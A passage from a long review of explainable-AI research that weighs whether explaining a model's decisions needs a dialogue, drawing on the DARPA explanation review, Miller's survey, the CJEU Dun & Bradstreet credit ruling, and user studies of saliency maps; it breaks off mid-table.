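They use the term "moving target problem" for the need to keep explaining a system that keeps learning. Suppose the loan officers have worked out that the model is too harsh on the self-employed, and the bank then retrains it on better data. The officers will go on overriding refusals that are now correct. The 2021 list therefore includes the principle that explanation is never a "one-off". However, the bank could meet this need without a conversation, by sending every officer a notice about the change.

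### Each side modelling the other

The review's most demanding claim is that explaining is a "co-adaptive" process, in which each party adjusts to the other. Mueller and colleagues hold that explainer and explainee each need a mental model of the other's mental model.

For example, an applicant tells a loan officer that she has no debts. The officer realises that by "debts" she means money she has failed to repay, so he asks about her car loan. She realises from his next question that he thinks she has seen her credit file, and tells him that she hasn't. Each has learned something about what the other believes, and they can now talk about the same facts.

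To take the officer's part, software would need to represent what the applicant believes and be able to revise that representation. Mueller and colleagues borrow rules for "team players" from earlier work by Klein and others. Under these rules, a machine should model its partners' intentions, adapt when one of them is struggling, signal what it is doing and be able to negotiate goals. The researchers proposed these requirements, but the review does not show that meeting them improves people's understanding.

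Much of the support for co-adaptation comes from earlier writers' opinions. Mueller and colleagues write that there is broad consensus that explanation is a dialogue, and cite Moore, Swartout, Brézillon and others who worked on expert systems. These researchers knew a great deal about how explanatory programs fail, but agreement among people who favour a design is weak evidence that it works better than a well-written page of explanation.

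The psychological models in the review fit the claim poorly. Only one of the models that Mueller and colleagues reproduce as diagrams explicitly involves two people. According to the review, the others all seem to describe self-explanation. Johnson and Johnson (1993) derived the two-person model from transcripts of experts explaining statistical analysis to novices, and found that the experts added information when they had reached a subgoal of the task. This finding describes how the experts explained, but not how much the novices learned.

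Berry and Broadbent (1987) ran a more informative experiment, in which participants had to find out which factory had polluted a river while a computer advised them on which tests to run. Some received an explanation written by a person, and some could also ask why the computer had made a recommendation. People who received an explanation and had to talk through their reasoning did better than people who talked through their reasoning without an explanation. Both they and the people who had been able to ask why kept their advantage on later trials without help.

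Being able to ask questions helped people, but so did working through a given explanation aloud, which doesn't require the computer to model the person. The review's experimental evidence is therefore strongest for self-explanation, which many of the studies tested directly, and weakest for the idea that the system must adapt to the person. Clark's experiments on conversation support adaptation better, although they mostly concern identifying objects or following instructions.

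### Peirce's account of abduction

In *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020) looked for a theory behind these claims in the work of Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher and logician. Peirce described a form of reasoning called abduction, in which someone notices a surprising fact, sees that it would be unsurprising if a certain hypothesis were true, and concludes that there is reason to suspect the hypothesis is true.

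Later writers often treat abduction as a single inference. From Peirce's scattered writings, Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller assembled a longer process with five stages:

1. Something surprises the reasoner. A loan officer sees the model refuse a nurse with a steady job and no debts.
2. The reasoner thinks of possible explanations. Perhaps someone mistyped the nurse's income, or perhaps the model penalises people who have recently moved.
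3. The reasoner judges how plausible each one is. The officer checks the income and finds it correct.
4. The reasoner settles on one. The officer suspects the recent move.
5. The reasoner keeps testing it. Over the next few weeks, the officer watches what happens to other applicants who have just moved.

If this is how people come to understand a system, a ready-made explanation leaves out most of the process. A heat map or chart might suggest a hypothesis at the second stage, but the officer still has to judge it and test it on other cases. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend tools that help users discover when a system works well, when it fails and why. They also suggest letting users share what they find, so one officer's discovery about recent movers could save the others from repeating the work.

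The account gives a reason to connect triggers with exploration, since the process begins with a surprise and continues after the person settles on an answer. It offers less support for co-adaptation, because a geologist can go through all five stages in working out why a layer of rock is tilted without anyone modeling the geologist. Peirce's reasoner needs access to further evidence, but that evidence doesn't have to come from another person.

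Hoffman and colleagues believe that the analysis also explains why some explainable-AI projects succeed more than others. They say that most systems offer only local explanations and do not help people explore a program's limits, but they do not compare the results of projects that offer this help and projects that don't. As a guide to design, the Peircean account is plausible but still needs to be tested.

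### Miller's review and where it differs

Another large review, Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; published in a journal in 2019), surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and reached several of the same conclusions. Miller, a computer scientist, thought that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. This is a problem because the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help someone who doesn't.

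Several of Miller's main findings match what van Fraassen, Grice and Hilton had argued: people ask why-questions with an alternative in mind, expect only a cause or two, and fit their explanations to what they think the other person believes. Miller adds that biases influence which causes people select, and that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities. A statistical generalisation satisfies them only if it comes with a reason it holds.

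An example in the DARPA review fits the finding about probabilities. Vasilyeva and Lombrozo told people that visitors to a museum's portrait gallery are more likely to donate to the museum. People preferred an explanation that included a mechanism, namely that seeing faces makes visitors more generous. However, people can prefer an explanation without understanding more from it, and they would find the gallery explanation just as appealing if it were false.

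Miller illustrates the findings with an invented conversation between a user and a program that identifies insects and spiders from photographs. The user asks why the program labelled an animal a spider instead of a beetle, and the program answers that it counted eight legs, while a beetle has six. The user asks how it counted them, and the program highlights the legs on the picture. When the user objects that an octopus has eight legs too, the program replies that it can only classify arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders.

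A saliency map might have highlighted the legs, but it would not have included the leg count or the fact that beetles have six. By asking about the octopus, the user also learns about a limit of the whole program and not only about one photograph, although Miller set out to study explanations of particular events. Miller describes the exchange as idealised, so it illustrates what an explanatory system might do but is not evidence that people would learn more from one.

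The two reviews are not entirely independent. Mueller and colleagues cite Miller's work repeatedly, and in 2018 Miller wrote an article with Hoffman, Mueller, Klein and Clancey. Both reviews also draw on the same psychologists, including Hilton and Lombrozo. Their agreement shows that two teams read this literature similarly, which is weaker evidence than two separate sets of experiments with the same result.

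Mueller and colleagues disagree with Miller about what an explanation is. Miller counts it as two processes and a product. In the mental process, someone identifies the causes of an event and selects some of them, and the selected causes are the product. The social process transfers knowledge to the explainee. In Miller's terms, a chart that nobody has understood could still contain an explanation that the bank has failed to communicate. Mueller and colleagues would call the chart a candidate explanation.

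The word "transfer" also suggests that understanding passes from one person to another, an idea the critics of spoon feeding object to. Miller allows explainer and explainee to argue but doesn't require them to build the explanation together. This makes his account easier to reconcile with the realist view, since claims about the causes can be true or false before any conversation begins.

Miller and the DARPA team also differ in scope. Miller concentrates on why particular things happened, because he argues that people lose trust in a system when they cannot understand its individual decisions. The DARPA team wanted users to know how a system works and where it fails, and Hoffman complained that focusing on local explanation did not address the field's core problem. Miller's kind of explanation is more useful to someone who has been refused a loan, while a loan officer who will use the software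 for years would benefit more from knowing how it works and where it fails.

The reviews also treat abduction differently. Miller regards it as part of the mental process of finding causes but does not equate it with explanation, which also includes a product and a social process. By the same reasoning, the Peircean account is incomplete, because it covers in detail how one person finds an answer but only briefly how that person helps someone else understand it.

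### A refused customer and the limits of a fixed text

The four-part definition in the DARPA review allows for textbooks, which seem to count against the claim that explaining is an exchange because their readers never meet the author. The definition requires material that suits a person's knowledge, situation and goals. A textbook can meet that requirement without the reader being able to reply, as long as the author knows the reader well enough.

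A European court case provides a practical test of whether fitting a text to its reader is enough. In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what a company must tell someone harmed by an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had calculated automatically that she was not creditworthy.

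When CK asked how, the company sent her a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, this information showed that she had very good credit. It was short and easy to understand, but it did not match the decision she wanted explained.

Another Austrian court had already ruled in 2019 that the company had not told her enough. The company gave her nothing more, and the city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. When she challenged the refusal, a court-appointed expert said the company should give her the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that led to the same value. The expert said it should also give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers,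 so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The main purpose is to let them express their point of view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company also cannot use its system's complexity as an excuse.

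The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data. The DARPA team's table includes this question. In the two-fact loan model from the previous section, the bank could write, "Without the late payment, or with a lower debt, we would have approved your application." The attribution chart for the same model would not show the applicant this.

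The ruling supports the product view in one respect. The Court asked for information that a person can understand, but did not require the company to check that the person had understood it or discuss it with her. A well-written letter could meet that standard. The words "actually applied" also rule out a false explanation, even one the recipient finds satisfying and useful.

The law provides more than the letter. If a company makes a fully automated decision in order to enter into a contract, or with the person's consent, she also has the right to human intervention, to give her point of view and to contest the decision. The Court treated the explanation as preparation for that exchange. It also recognised that a person may be unable to check an explanation herself. If a company says the necessary information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which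 decides how much she may see.

CK's case shows the limits of a written explanation when the reader cannot ask questions about it. She had a good score but was refused, and the company's answer did not explain how both could be true. The Court ruled that the company must explain the difference. A truthful letter with the right comparison might have settled the matter at the start, so her case does not prove that every explanation needs a dialogue. But once the company had sent a letter that was wrong, better wording could not help her, and she needed someone there to answer a question. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling did not decide the dispute itself, which went back to the court in Vienna more than five years after the first judgment in her favour.

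## Studies of people explaining things to each other, 2018 to 2026

The DARPA review took most of its claims about explaining from other people's experiments and opinions. The researchers who wrote it then collected cases of their own, and others recorded or interviewed people who explain things. These studies show in detail how explainers adjust to their listeners, but they provide much less evidence that adjusting helps listeners understand.

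### Seventy-three cases of explaining

In *Explaining Explanation for "Explainable AI"*, Hoffman, Klein and Mueller (2018) said they were analysing a collection of cases in which people had explained computer systems outside the laboratory. Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) reported on 73 cases of explaining in *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things to Others*. Their study was archival, so they used existing material rather than staging explanations. They were most interested in explanations of complex systems and technologies.

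Researchers had paid more attention to explanations as sets of statements than to explaining as an activity. In Klein and colleagues' account, the explainer considers the learner's knowledge and perspective, then judges whether the learner is satisfied.

The researchers used the cases to build two models, one of local explaining and one of global explaining. Local explaining addresses why a device did something surprising, and global explaining addresses how a device works. A local question gives the explainer a clearer place to start. A loan officer who asks a colleague why the software refused a nurse with a steady job has revealed what surprised her, and the colleague can begin there. A new officer who asks how the software works may not have been surprised by anything, so the colleague has to choose a starting point and guess how much to cover.

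In many of the cases the explainer mixed the two. Klein and colleagues also concluded that people hold several mistaken beliefs about how explaining happens and what kind of explanation helps someone learn. The team's later papers use the cases to argue against the assumptions that an explanation is either local or global and that a learner simply absorbs what the explainer delivers.

The collection is a good source of ideas about explaining, but it cannot show how common or how effective any practice is. People are more likely to remember and write down an explanation that went unusually well or badly than an ordinary one. The researchers who interpreted the cases had also argued in the earlier DARPA review that explaining is a process, and someone who thought of it as handing over information might have sorted the cases differently.

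### Explaining an event to oneself

The same researchers studied how people work out an explanation when no one gives them one. In *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*, Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023) analysed 23 cases in which people tried to make sense of complex situations. In their model, a person builds a story as a chain of states and judges at each link whether one state could plausibly have led to the next.

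An example from earlier research on language illustrates such a judgement. Most people who read that a bottle rolled off a shelf and smashed on the floor accept the story at once, because they have seen fragile things fall and break. If they read instead that the bottle melted on the floor, they hesitate. They can make sense of this by imagining a metal room heated like an oven, but little in their experience supports that extra assumption.

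Suppose the loan officer suspects that the software refused the nurse because she had recently moved house. To believe this, the officer needs to see how the move could have led to the refusal. Perhaps the credit agency still had the nurse's old address, so the software could not find her record and treated her as someone with no credit history. If the officer knows that the agency updates addresses every day, she can reject the first of these steps and has to look for another explanation. A chart of feature attributions shows her only a fact about the applicant and its effect on the score, so she has to work out the steps between them herself.

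The officer may fill in the gap wrongly. Klein and colleagues cite the organisational theorist Karl Weick's view that plausibility drives this kind of reasoning more than accuracy does. Every step in her story about the old address could be believable even if the model never used the address. A colleague who knows the software could ask which step she doubts and deal with only that one, but a printed list of steps might let her find the weak one herself.

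### Commentators whose audience cannot interrupt

In 2018 Jonathan Dodge and colleagues studied how commentators explain matches of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies and fight in real time. They analysed 10 videos featuring 16 commentators. A commentator is in a similar position to someone explaining an AI system, because the commentator can see what a player does but cannot ask for the player's reasons during the match.

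Dodge and colleagues classified the commentators' remarks by the question each one implicitly answered. The commentators mostly told viewers what was happening and what could happen next, and seldom explained why a player had or had not done something. This is a useful corrective, because philosophers and psychologists who write about explanation have concentrated on why-questions. But commentators have little time to give reasons during a fast match, and the study did not measure what viewers wanted or understood.

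These commentators also explain things well without any reply from their viewers. There were 16 of them in 10 videos, so at least some worked with a partner, and their viewers were overhearing a conversation. Fox Tree's experiment with tangrams suggests that a conversation may be easier to follow than one person talking alone.

### Interviews with people who build and use AI

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, from spam filters to military command systems. The researchers used the interviews, which averaged 23 minutes, to write a "playbook" that lists what people in different roles want explained and who else they need to be able to ask.

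The researchers expected all 18 interviewees to want more and better explanations. Only three said outright that they wanted explanations of how the AI works, and several said they did not need to know or did not care. The interviewees were more willing to say that other people needed explanations than that they themselves did.

Many people wanted to try the system out or talk to someone who knew it. One, who had worked in data analysis, described changing one input at a time to see what happened, checking the tool's answer against an independent analysis, and giving up on the tool if it still made no sense. This person had also valued sitting beside the developers, because being friendly with them made it easier to ask "a lot of dumb questions".

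This interviewee had also understood a complicated modelling topic better from a stranger's YouTube video than from anyone else's explanation. Hoffman and colleagues present this as an example of people needing access to other people. But a video is close to a one-shot explanation. This one may have worked because the viewer went looking for it with a question in mind and could have switched to another at any time.

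The interviews also complicate IBM's idea of matching an explanation to each role. Sixteen of the 18 people interviewed had worked in more than one role, and people in different roles often wanted the same thing explained in the same way. They asked more often about how a system works than about a single decision, and many wanted information that a feature attribution for one decision doesn't provide. They asked what data the developers had trained the model on, whether those data were biased, and whether they resembled the cases the model now had to handle. They also wanted to see unusual cases near the limits of what the system could do.

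The researchers recruited the interviewees through professional contacts. All had postgraduate degrees, and they were chosen for their experience with such systems, not because a system had been used to make decisions about them, as the bank's model is for loan applicants. The interviewers began by discussing how different people need different explanations, and later asked for experiences in which "more knowledge would have helped". Both would encourage people to ask for more explanation, so the indifference of some interviewees is more believable. What people say they want may also differ from what would help them. The interviewee who changed inputs one at a time may have formed a better mental model of each tool, or may only have felt more confident.

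### Monitoring and scaffolding

In 2021, Katharina Rohlfing and a large group of colleagues from linguistics, psychology, computer science and other fields described what the explainer and explainee each do during an explanation. They objected even to explanations that a system tailors to the individual. For example, a bank's software might pick a chart to suit an applicant's recorded role, expertise and preferences, but this treats her understanding as fixed before the explanation begins. They wanted explainers to follow her understanding as it changes.

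In their account, the explainer does this by monitoring and scaffolding. Monitoring means watching for signs of whether the explainee understands, such as a nod, a frown or a wrong guess. Scaffolding means helping the explainee do slightly more than they could alone, and withdrawing the help once they no longer need it. The term "scaffolding" comes from research on how adults help children with tasks. In one study, parents demonstrating an action made larger movements when their child's attention wandered.

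The framework can be written with three quantities, each of which can change with time t:

- C(t) is what the explainee understands about the explanandum.
- M(t) is the explainer's estimate of C(t). The explainer has to infer it from signals because nobody can observe C(t) directly.
- G(t) is what the explainer wants the explainee to understand.

Monitoring keeps M(t) up to date, and scaffolding is meant to reduce the difference Δ(G(t), M(t)). Rohlfing and colleagues do not give a formula for Δ. They list how explainers work out and respond to this difference among their questions for future research.

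Their example is a jobseeker to whom a program recommends an unusual combination of training courses. Suppose he used to run a warehouse, the courses are in bookkeeping and health services, and an adviser at the job centre explains the recommendation to him.

The adviser first tells him that people with similar work histories found jobs after taking these two courses. Her goal, G, is for him to see why the program chose the courses, and she assumes he knows what health services are. He frowns and says he could never be a nurse. He evidently thinks the course is about looking after patients, so she changes her estimate, M.

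She leaves the statistics aside and tells him that hospitals need people to order and store supplies, much as he did at the warehouse. This is scaffolding because it connects the unfamiliar course to something he already understands. He replies that it sounds like stock control with bandages. That is better evidence of understanding than a nod because he has put the idea in his own words.

The adviser now gives less help, asking him to guess what the bookkeeping course is for instead of telling him. He works out that whoever orders the supplies has to stay within a budget, then asks whether he could take both courses in the evenings. He began by wondering why the program recommended the courses and now wants to know whether he can take them, so the explanandum has changed. Rohlfing and colleagues think that this is normal in everyday explanations and that explainer and explainee often settle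 what needs explaining only as they talk.

The conversation went well by the framework's measure, because what he now seems to understand matches what she wanted him to understand. But the adviser may have invented the connection with the warehouse. The program compared him with similar clients, and nothing in the conversation tests whether stock control affected its recommendation. The framework measures the explainee's progress against the explainer's goal, so a conversation can count as a success even when the explainer is wrong about the model.

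The evidence for monitoring comes largely from tasks other than explaining. Rohlfing and colleagues cite Clark and Krych's Lego experiment, in which errors were eight times as common among pairs who could not monitor each other. They acknowledge that researchers still have to check whether such findings hold for explanatory conversations, and that little is known about which kinds of scaffolding occur in them.

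### What recordings of explanations have added

Researchers connected with this group have since recorded people explaining everyday things, often games, and asked them about their explanations afterwards. *Adding Why to What?* (2023) examines 20 explanations of a game. It distinguishes a thing's architecture (its parts and how they work) from its relevance (what the parts are for and why they matter). The explainers usually described the architecture first and the relevance later. When they watched themselves on video, they said the listener had needed to know the basic components before the less tangible points. They said they switched between architecture and relevance because of misunderstandings or because the listener needed particular knowledge.

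The board game Quarto shows why both are necessary. It has 16 pieces that differ in height, colour, shape and whether the top is hollow or solid. A player wins by completing a line of four pieces that share one of these properties, but the opponent chooses which piece the player must place. An explainer can describe all of this in a minute, but a beginner takes longer to appreciate that handing over the wrong piece loses the game. A loan chart covers only part of the architecture, because it shows how far each fact moved the score but not what the applicant could do about it.

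*Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations* (2024) reports interviews with nine explainers before and after they explained something, and again while they watched a recording of the explanation. Their assumptions about what the listener knew were vague at first and became firmer as they went on. They often ended the explanation even though they thought the listener still had gaps.

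Rohlfing's framework allows for this, since an explainer may lower the goal partway through, and Clark's standard of understanding well enough for current purposes would allow it too. But an explainer might also stop out of boredom or politeness, and an observer could not tell the difference. The explainers' growing confidence also does not prove that their beliefs about the listeners became more accurate. To check that, a researcher would have to test the listeners and compare the results with those beliefs.

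Such a test would have to specify what counts as understanding. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) distinguishes comprehension, which is knowing that something is the case, from "enabledness", which is being able to do or decide something. Each can be shallow or deep, and gains in one usually depend on gains in the other. For example, a beginner at Quarto might recite the rule about choosing the opponent's piece and still hand over the piece that loses the game, while a child who has played for years might never make that mistake but be unable to explain how she avoids it.

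The distinction matters for how researchers test explanations. An applicant who can state that her debt counted most against her would do well on a comprehension test, but she might still be unable to decide whether to pay off her car loan or her credit card before she applies again. A developer may need comprehension more, while a loan officer needs to be able to decide when to override the software. The proposal is conceptual and does not show that conversation produces either kind of understanding better than a written page does.

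These recordings are more direct evidence about explaining than the 73 archival cases, because the researchers could see what the explainers did and question them about it. But a game has published rules, which an experienced player usually knows. People explaining a neural network's output are usually much less certain of the facts, and may skillfully adapt a mistaken account to the listener.

### Readers who judged explanations without an exchange

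Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues found in 2017 that readers' judgements of explanations followed clear patterns even when the readers could not take part in an exchange. The study used 24 answers to eight questions about history, public health, law and social policy from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each of 235 participants read one answer, rated from 1 to 7 whether it was a good explanation, and then rated it on 20 other attributes.

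The researchers averaged the quality ratings for each answer and calculated how strongly they correlated with various properties of the answers. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and a negative correlation means that answers with more of the property tended to get lower ratings.

| Property of the answer | Correlation with rated quality |
|---|---|
| Its parts fit together | 0.82 |
| It is well expressed | 0.79 |
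| It cites many separate causes | 0.64 |
| It is long | 0.60 |
| It seems complex | 0.49 |
| It fits what the reader already knows | 0.47 |
| It has gaps | −0.65 |

In a second experiment, Zemla and colleagues wrote two explanations citing different causes for each of six facts, then joined the two to make a third. Ninety people each read one version per fact. They rated the joined version above the average of the two separate versions for all six facts, and 75 of the 90 gave joined versions higher ratings overall. This is hard to reconcile with Miller's finding that people expect only a cause or two. Zemla and colleagues suggest that people want enough causes to make an event seem inevitable.

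Both experiments count against the strictest conceptual reading of the exchange view, which is that nothing is an explanation until it works for someone in an exchange. Participants readily judged a text as a good or bad explanation without asking its writer anything. The results also suggest that designers can predict and fix some of the flaws readers will dislike in a one-shot explanation, such as a missing step, before anyone reads it.

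Zemla and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the answers. In the second experiment people rated how much they had learned, but those ratings may have been wrong. Some of what they read was false. One explanation of why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy cited a falling death rate, although the death rate had risen slightly. Zemla and colleagues suspect that people who are not asked to judge whether a cause is real may assume that it is. A false account of a loan refusal could therefore be more convincing if it is well written and cites many causes.

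The averages also hide differences between readers. About ten people rated each answer in the first experiment, and the analysis compared answers, not readers. An answer that five people rated highly and five rated poorly could get the same average as one that all ten found passable. If the exchange view is right, readers should differ in this way, because the same words suit one person and not another. The participants also had not asked the questions themselves, so most probably had no puzzle of their own for the answer to resolve.

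The Psychonomic Society commentary *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* relates these experiments to the psychologist Deanna Kuhn's earlier work on argument. Kuhn asked people what causes problems such as unemployment and repeat offending, what else might cause them, and what evidence would help decide between the possibilities. Participants in Zemla's experiments did not have to consider alternatives, and an answer's internal coherence predicted its rating better than its fit with what they already knew. A conversation could help if the other person raised an alternative the reader had not thought of. Readers might also consider alternatives on their own if Kuhn's questions were printed under the text.

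### Whether machines should explain as people do

None of the studies of explainers described above compared people who could respond to an explanation with people who received the same words but could not respond. This comparison would be easy to make with a board game, using Schober and Clark's method. One learner would talk to the explainer, a second would watch the recording, and both would then play several games against the same opponent. The result would show how much being able to respond helps people learn to do something, which is harder than picking out the right tangram.

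Even a large benefit would not settle how an AI system should explain itself, because people have many poor habits of explaining, and a system that copied them closely would copy those habits too. Chi's untrained tutors mostly lectured. The explainers in *Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations* often stopped while they believed the listener still had gaps in understanding. Five of the professionals interviewed by Hoffman and colleagues complained that explanations always came at the wrong level of detail, and most of those explanations presumably came from people.

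Machines and people also have different strengths. The adviser at the job centre noticed a frown, which a web page cannot do. But she could only guess why the program had recommended those courses, whereas software with access to the program could test whether changing the jobseeker's work history changed the recommendation. The purpose of monitoring is to find out what the other person has misunderstood, and designers might do better to pursue that goal than to imitate the nods and pauses people use to achieve it.

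People may also behave differently when the explainer is a machine. Rohlfing and colleagues point out that an explainee is eventually under pressure to show that the explanation has worked. The jobseeker might have nodded at "health services" to avoid seeming slow, and the adviser would have continued to misjudge what he knew. Rohlfing's group thinks this pressure may be weaker with an artificial system, and cites an experiment by Howley and colleagues in which students asked more questions when learning with a robot than with a human teacher. If this holds more widely, people's questions to a machine could reveal confusion they would have hidden from a human adviser.

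## What people learn from saliency maps and feature attributions, 2018 to 2026

If being able to ask questions matters, people should often fail to learn from fixed heat maps. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 experiments on saliency maps for images. The maps sometimes improved people's performance, but they often made no difference and sometimes made it worse. Müller counted only how well people did a task, because people often like explanations that don't help them.

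The results depend on the task. Predicting which loan applications a model will refuse is a task about the model, while deciding whether an applicant will repay is a task about the applicant. Müller found that saliency maps helped more often in tasks about the model, and usually on cases the model had got wrong. When people had to judge the image itself, maps usually helped only on cases the model had got right. This may be because a map that highlights the wrong part of an image can reveal a fault in the model, but a map can guide a viewer to the right part only if the model has found it.

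### Predicting the model's output

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested how well 64 people with technical backgrounds could predict what a neural network would do. For each of 14 photographs, participants predicted whether the network would recognise the cat or horse in it. They first studied 12 similar photographs, six that the network had classified correctly and six incorrectly. Half the participants also saw a saliency map for each of these examples, but nobody saw a map for the photograph they had to judge.

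Participants who saw maps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who did not. The difference was barely statistically significant and equals less than one extra photograph out of 14. With or without maps, participants correctly predicted fewer than half of the network's errors. They expected it to succeed on 67.3% of the photographs, but it succeeded on 42.9%.

The maps had a larger effect on what people noticed. Participants also listed the features they thought the network responded to. Of the features listed by people who saw maps, 83.9% were things a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, compared with 54.6% for people who saw no maps. People without maps more often mentioned the background or colour. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that maps distract people from properties of the whole image, such as brightness and contrast, which may affect the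 network's output but have no location to highlight.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found much larger benefits on some tasks and none on another. They recruited 1,150 online workers and gave each of them one of three tasks:

- Wolves and huskies: the researchers had trained the model on biased photographs, so it relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
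- Leaves: the model distinguished two plant families that people cannot tell apart by the shape of the leaf.
- Foxes: the model often confused red foxes with kit foxes, and half the examples were mistakes.

Participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. They did this three times. While studying, some also saw heat maps from one of six methods. A control group saw maps from a program that marked whatever stood out in each image, without using the model. Nobody saw maps during the tests, so the maps could help only if participants had learned something from them that applied to new images.

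| Task | No map | Map unrelated to the model | Best of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves and huskies | 62% | 59% | 82% |
| Leaves | 75% | 77% | 85% |
| Foxes | 60% | 56% | 60% |

These scores are averages over the three tests, and guessing would give 50%. Comparing only the best of six methods overstates the maps' benefit a little, but three methods were significantly better than no map on the wolves, and three on the leaves. The control maps matter because a colourful picture might itself make people pay more attention. On the wolves and foxes, people did slightly worse with the control maps than with no map, so extra attention doesn't explain the large gain on the wolves.

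### When maps reveal a shortcut

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the wolf task in their 2016 paper on LIME. They showed ten of a biased classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing them, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no comparison group, so some students might have noticed the snow just by looking again. Colin and colleagues' experiment did have one, and it confirms that maps can reveal this kind of fault.

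These viewers were well placed to learn from a map. They knew that snow is not part of a wolf, so they could see what was wrong without help. The experiment also gave them a definite question, what the model was relying on, and the answer was a place in the picture. The pattern was easy to see because several maps all highlighted snow. A developer checking a new model often has the same question and the same kind of knowledge.

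The leaf result is more surprising, because the participants were not botanists. To predict the model's answers, they had to learn a new strategy based on details such as the veins and edge of the leaf. Maps could show them where to look, and the two families differed enough there for them to see it.

Foxes are harder because both species have the same parts in the same places. A map that highlights the ears shows where the model's evidence is, but not whether the model responded to their size, shape or colour. Colin and colleagues call this the difference between "where" and "what". Across their three tasks, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this correlation is suggestive at best.

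If they are right, the fox maps failed because they left something out. A caption describing the relevant shape might have supplied it, even though a caption is also fixed. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against treating attributions as a complete explanation than against one-shot explanations.

Attributions have also helped people with other kinds of data. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) lists earlier experiments in which attributions improved people's judgements about the sentiment of film reviews, fake reviews and the risk of low blood oxygen. In an experiment on house prices, they helped little and sometimes did harm. The fake-review result calls for caution because, as Alqaraawi and colleagues report, highlighting words made people trust the model's predictions more even when the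 words were chosen at random.

### Noticing that the model is wrong

A loan officer needs to recognise when the software makes a bad decision, but doesn't need to predict every decision it makes. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people recognise bad decisions, using 19 small experiments with 50 online participants each. In some of them, participants saw a photograph of a bird and a Grad-CAM heat map for the model's prediction, but not the name of the species. They accepted as correct 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones.

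In another experiment, participants saw four maps of the same bird, each for a different species, and had to pick the map for the right species. They chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model had been right, but only 26.4% of the time when it had been wrong. Guessing would give 25%, so the maps gave people almost no help in correcting the model's mistakes.

Kim and colleagues had no comparison group without maps, because people who saw neither a map nor a species name would have had no basis for an answer. Their experiments therefore cannot show that the maps caused people to accept wrong predictions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticises Kim and colleagues for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales and for hiding some of what the models had computed. That criticism is about models that compare a picture with stored examples,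 which they also tested, and it applies less to the task of choosing among four heat maps.

The participants still wanted explanations. On average, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses, and 10.9 points in high-risk uses. These preferences are weak evidence of how much the explanations had taught them. When participants learned their scores, they lowered their ratings of how well they understood the method.

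Nguyen and colleagues showed 320 people photographs, each with a model's label and confidence score, and asked whether the label was right. A comparison group saw only this information, while some participants also saw a heat map and others also saw the three most similar training images with the same label. A third of the labels were correct, and half of the wrong ones were for images the researchers had altered to fool the model.

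| Shown with the label | Everyday photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Score and Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Score and map from a second method | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Score and map drawn without the model | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Score and three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

For everyday photographs, the differences among the three kinds of map were not significant, even though one kind outlined the most prominent object and contained no information about the model. For dog breeds, people did significantly worse with the second method's maps, or with similar images, than with the score alone. Most participants couldn't tell similar breeds apart, so a picture of a nearly identical dog may have made a wrong label look right.

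The test images were, as a mix, harder than those a user would normally meet. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and adjusted for how often easy and hard images occur, the maps did better. On everyday photographs, people with maps were six to eight percentage points more accurate than a rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence. People with only the confidence score were four points more accurate than the rule, so about half of the gain may have come from the maps. But the results for people with maps include maps drawn without the model, which may help simply by pointing out the main object.

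### Making decisions with the model's help

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, directly tested whether it matters if a saliency map is sound. They asked 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs. Most also saw a prediction from a fairly accurate model, and some of these saw a saliency map too. The map came from that model, from a second model trained on misleading backgrounds, or from a random process that highlighted areas away from the face.

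| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Photograph and prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and map from the same model | 8.0 |
| Prediction and map from the misled model | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 |
| Prediction from an AI introduced as "Pat" | 8.0 |

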